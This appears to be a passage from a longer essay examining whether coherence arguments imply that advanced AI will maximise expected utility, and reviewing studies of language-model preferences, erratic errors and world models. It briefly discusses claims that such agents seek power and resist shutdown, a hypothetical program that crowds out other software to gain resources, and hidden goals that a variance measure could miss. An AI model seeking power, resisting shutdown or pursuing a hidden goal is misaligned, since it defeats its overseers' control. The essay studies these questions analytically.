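A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. According to the coherence argument, sufficiently advanced agents will maximise expected utility, because an agent that doesn't is liable to follow dominated strategies, and sufficiently advanced agents won't follow them. People who make this argument often add that these agents will seek power and resist shutdown.

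The simple pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance and knows that the trader will leave after any refusal. It can foresee that if it traded for B, it would then accept the last offer and end up with A. So when it holds C, it is choosing between keeping C and paying another £2 to get A back, and it refuses the second offer. It has paid only £1, for something it prefers to A. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that also work on agents with foresight, but these need further assumptions.

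As the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), no theorem establishes the first premise. The result people cite most often is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It shows that an agent's choices among lotteries maximise expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
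- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one it prefers.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem is not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments are, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

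Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it, but she may well still be unable to choose. In that case she has a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. A trader might try to exploit her by getting her to swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, so she keeps the album once she has given up the egg. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices.

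A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought the case against completeness needed more argument and that there might be other ways to set up the exploitation. Others said people had always used "coherence theorem" more loosely than Thornley did. Neither reply contains the missing theorem. If Thornley is right, predicting such an agent requires knowing which options it has already turned down as well as which it has now, and the umbrella formula doesn't include past options.

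### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Five years earlier, Shah had argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the exact history of its twitches and 0 to every other history. Even the agent that went from A to C to B to A could have wanted that exact sequence of trades. So an agent can maximise a utility function without pursuing goals in the ordinary sense, let alone dangerous ones.

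Some of his readers replied that the robot differs from a chess program in how simply its goal can be described. The robot's utility function has to list every twitch, so it is as long as the behaviour it describes. "Win the game" is a short description of a chess program, yet it predicts the program's moves in positions nobody has seen.

A later critic argued that training would remove any tendency to trade in circles, because engineers who grade an AI system on its results give low marks to strategies that do this. Shah's defenders accepted that this was a good argument, but pointed out that it relies on a fact about how people train AI systems. They added that the theorems apply only if the system has preferences over outcomes, which must be shown first. Shah himself thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents, and objected only to the claim that this follows from mathematics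 alone.

Grace (2021) defended a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, that the arguments describe a pressure towards pursuing goals. One of Shah's readers suggested that this pressure might arise because any part of a system that pursues goals will tend to get rid of whatever interferes with them. This is plausible, but it leaves open how strong the pressure is and how much it has affected existing systems.

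In another exchange under Shah's essay, a reader remarked that superhuman chess programs, which look entirely goal-directed, had never tried to shut down other programs to get more computing power. Someone else described how one might. A chess program that searches very widely early in a game could fill the computer's memory, and the operating system might then stop other programs to free some. The chess program would play better afterwards, so training would reinforce the wide search, even though it has no representation of the other programs. The first reader answered that this depends on how the operating system manages memory, which no theorem about utility maximisers covers. An engineer who knew about memory could prevent the problem without any theory of agents. This imaginary example shows how "goal-directed" can be a leaky abstraction.

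### Measuring a language model's utilities

A researcher can avoid Shah's objection by fixing the list of outcomes before looking at any choices. A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs. If 500 numbers, one for each outcome, correctly predict most of the choices between these pairs, including choices the researcher didn't use to find the numbers, the utility function contains real information.

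Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models, among them OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put every question in both orders and combined the results. They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average, μ, with variance σ², so that the model picks *x* over *y* with probability

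Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should pick *x* 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that this formula predicted held-out choices better for more capable models. They also looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of cases, because two of the eight possible combinations are circular. In the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent.

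They then tested the expected utility formula by including lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. As models became more capable, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an election. This is the closest anyone has come to testing Yudkowsky's prediction that large networks will roughly multiply value by likelihood, and the result supports it. But his prediction was about how systems would divide resources among conflicting plans, and these models only answered questions.

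By one measure, however, larger models were further from the ideal agent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, and this kind of curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Suppose a reward *n* months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.1*n*) as much as an immediate one. Then $1,080 in a month is worth only $982, so $1,000 now is better. But if both payments are a year further off, the $1,000 is worth $455 and the $1,080 is worth $470, so the later payment is better. An agent that applied this curve at every date would prefer the later payment a year ahead, then switch to the earlier one as it approached. A trader could charge it once for securing the later payment and again for switching back.

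### Changes of wording

GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. Critics have found many cases in which the preferences a model expresses depend on how it is asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had language models evaluate cover letters and found that the cultural preferences they expressed depended on whether they compared letters or rated them one at a time, how many points the rating scale had, and whether the prompt asked for reasons. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach could also change the results. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' stated principles with their choices in concrete cases and varied the wording, for instance by describing the same medical programme in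 different ways.

Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent between the two options in every pair. This is a reasonable way to find out whether there is a preference beneath the noise. But an engineer who builds on a model's preferences uses one wording at a time, and she can't predict from the average what the model will do with that wording.

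A model might also switch between several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that assuming several rankings predicts a model's choices better than assuming one. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

The model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Its usual choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent, much as the consistent judges reached contradictory majority decisions. If models work this way, Ngo's picture of an agent as a coalition may describe them better than a single utility function does.

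Tests of models' preferences about money also give conflicting results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checked the standard conditions for having a utility function and found that models met transitivity, continuity and a preference for more over less perfectly or almost perfectly. It concluded that language models broadly behave like agents with stable, measurable preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that no single utility function could reproduce models' average judgements of offers with prices attached.

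The two findings are compatible because the second test is stricter. It assumes that the utility of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. If a mug is worth $8 and a lamp $20, a free mug must be as good as a lamp for $12. A model could rank mugs, lamps and sums of money without cycles and still get such differences wrong. People might also fail this test without being irrational, since a dollar can matter more to someone who has already spent a lot. But software that turns a customer's description of what she wants into prices must get the differences right.

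*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using these tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. It also notes that a common training method scores a model's answers with a reward model, on the assumption that a single number can represent each answer's quality. Some of the consistency in these models may therefore come from how engineers train them, in which case it wouldn't show that intelligence by itself produces consistency.

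### From answers to actions

All of these results concern what models say they would choose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, choose one of two tasks and then do it. The tasks included sorting words, answering a question and starting on a piece of professional work.

The models more often chose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Given the choice, a model would pick an otherwise similar question about 86 per cent of the time. As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones.

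This is better evidence than a hypothetical choice, and it covers newer models. Wang and colleagues still had to correct for large position biases, because several models tended to favour a task for being listed first, or for being listed second. Choosing a task is also a small action, and the models chose between two options, as in the earlier tests. Using a utility function the way it is used in the umbrella model would require evidence that it also predicts other kinds of behaviour.

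In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for this. They first measured the utilities that seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, assigned to outcomes such as saving lives in various countries or adopting various policies. A single ranking for each model and subject correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Other language models compared pairs of finished pieces without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

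An agent that wanted the outcomes it ranked highly should have done better work for them. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Prompt urging it to do well against one that didn't | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer against "a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
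| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so it is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges could recognise it. The last suggests that the models took some account of what the sponsor would fund, at least when training had probably taught them to avoid it.

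A defender of the rational-agent model could reply that the AI models didn't believe in the sponsor, or that they cared more about following instructions than about anything it might fund. Either could be true, but then an observer who knows a model's ranking of 500 outcomes can't predict its work without also knowing what it believes and how much weight it gives to instructions. The utilities were accurate in the setting where Zhou and Ackerman measured them but didn't predict the models' work in the next one. In this respect they were more like a moth's fitness than the permittivity of water, the two examples compared earlier.

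### Systematic and random errors

An idealised rational agent has no reason to get the same problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail because they consistently do the wrong thing or because they do different things at random. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

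error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers vary around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.

Researchers tested the 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Some tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge or about AI safety, and others involved repairing software through a series of actions. In all of the tasks, the random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

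Longer attempts might have a larger random share of error because harder problems take longer. To test this, Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each problem at the median length. The longer attempts still had a much larger random share, although the two groups were similarly accurate. This rules out problem difficulty as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic answers, because a model may reason for longer on the attempts where its reasoning happens to go wrong.

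The effect of size was less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer systematic and random errors. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more systematic. On the hardest questions, the random share tended to rise, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues found a clearer rise when they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their ability to identify that point improved faster than their ability to move towards it consistently. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

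The measure itself gives some reason for caution. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If we score a right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), and measure error by squared distance, then:

- error = 0.4 × 2 = 0.8
- bias² = 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32
- variance = 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48

so the random share is 60 per cent. A better model that is right 90 per cent of the time has an error of 0.2, a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18. Its random share is 90 per cent, although it makes a quarter as many mistakes and varies much less. In this example the random share always equals the accuracy. So some of the rise on the hardest questions may have occurred simply because larger models got more of them right. This can't explain the results on length, because accuracy was about the same in the longer attempts.

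Low bias also doesn't show that a system lacks a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks with clear right answers, and said they didn't think these tasks rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent. They expected bias to dominate in very capable systems whose training did reward the wrong thing. A system with a consistent hidden goal might reach it by a different route each time, and a measure that compares routes would count this as randomness. High bias doesn't show that a system has a wrong goal either, since a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it consistently without pursuing anything.

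The distinction still matters to anyone building on these systems. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same, as von Neumann's work on voting would suggest. But engineers can't average over repeated attempts at an irreversible action, such as sending a payment.

### Recovering an agent's model of the world

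The umbrella formula needs probabilities as well as utilities. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, a capable agent's behaviour must reveal accurate probabilities for the outcomes of its actions. They assume only that the agent is good at reaching goals, not that it satisfies any axioms of rationality.

Their theorem concerns a Markov decision process without rewards. The process has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can always see its current state and can get from any state to any other. A researcher gives the agent goals made up of several steps, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and tell her it is broken". The number of steps is the goal's depth. The agent is competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of at most *n* steps, its chance of success is at least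 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a gate. The researcher tells the agent to pull it 100 times so that the gate opens either at most 20 times or more than 20 times, and the agent must commit itself to one of these with its first action. A competent agent will usually commit to the likelier result. The researcher asks again with 21, 22 and so on. If the agent switches at about 30, the gate must open roughly 30 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues use questions of this kind to estimate the probability *P* of every possible move between states, and prove that the error of each estimate is at most

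√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 7 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and within about 2 for goals of 1,001 steps. Raising δ to 0.5 widens the error at 1,001 steps to only 3 points. The bound is much less useful for rare events. With δ at 0.1 and 1,001 steps, it allows an error of 0.0015 for an event with probability 0.001, so the agent needn't have learned that the event can happen.

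Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly while its behaviour gives no information about the probabilities.

They tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents given more experience could reach deeper goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. On average, the error fell in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem. The method worked even though the agents always failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. That is encouraging for real systems, whose abilities are also uneven, though a world with 20 states is very small.

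Savage's observer got a woman's probability for inflation wrong because he didn't know how much she valued the prize. Richens and colleagues avoid this difficulty by setting the goals themselves. Their method therefore can't be used to find out what an agent wants when nobody has given it a goal, and it works only if the agent pursues the goals it is given. It also recovers how the world works, to the extent that the agent's success depends on it, but not necessarily what the agent believes. The theorem shows that this information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

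Richens and colleagues considered it unclear what would follow if an agent sees only part of its surroundings, as nearly all real agents do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such agents and to ones that act partly at random. To apply the bound to a language model, someone would still have to show that the model succeeds reliably at long goals in a world whose states they can list.
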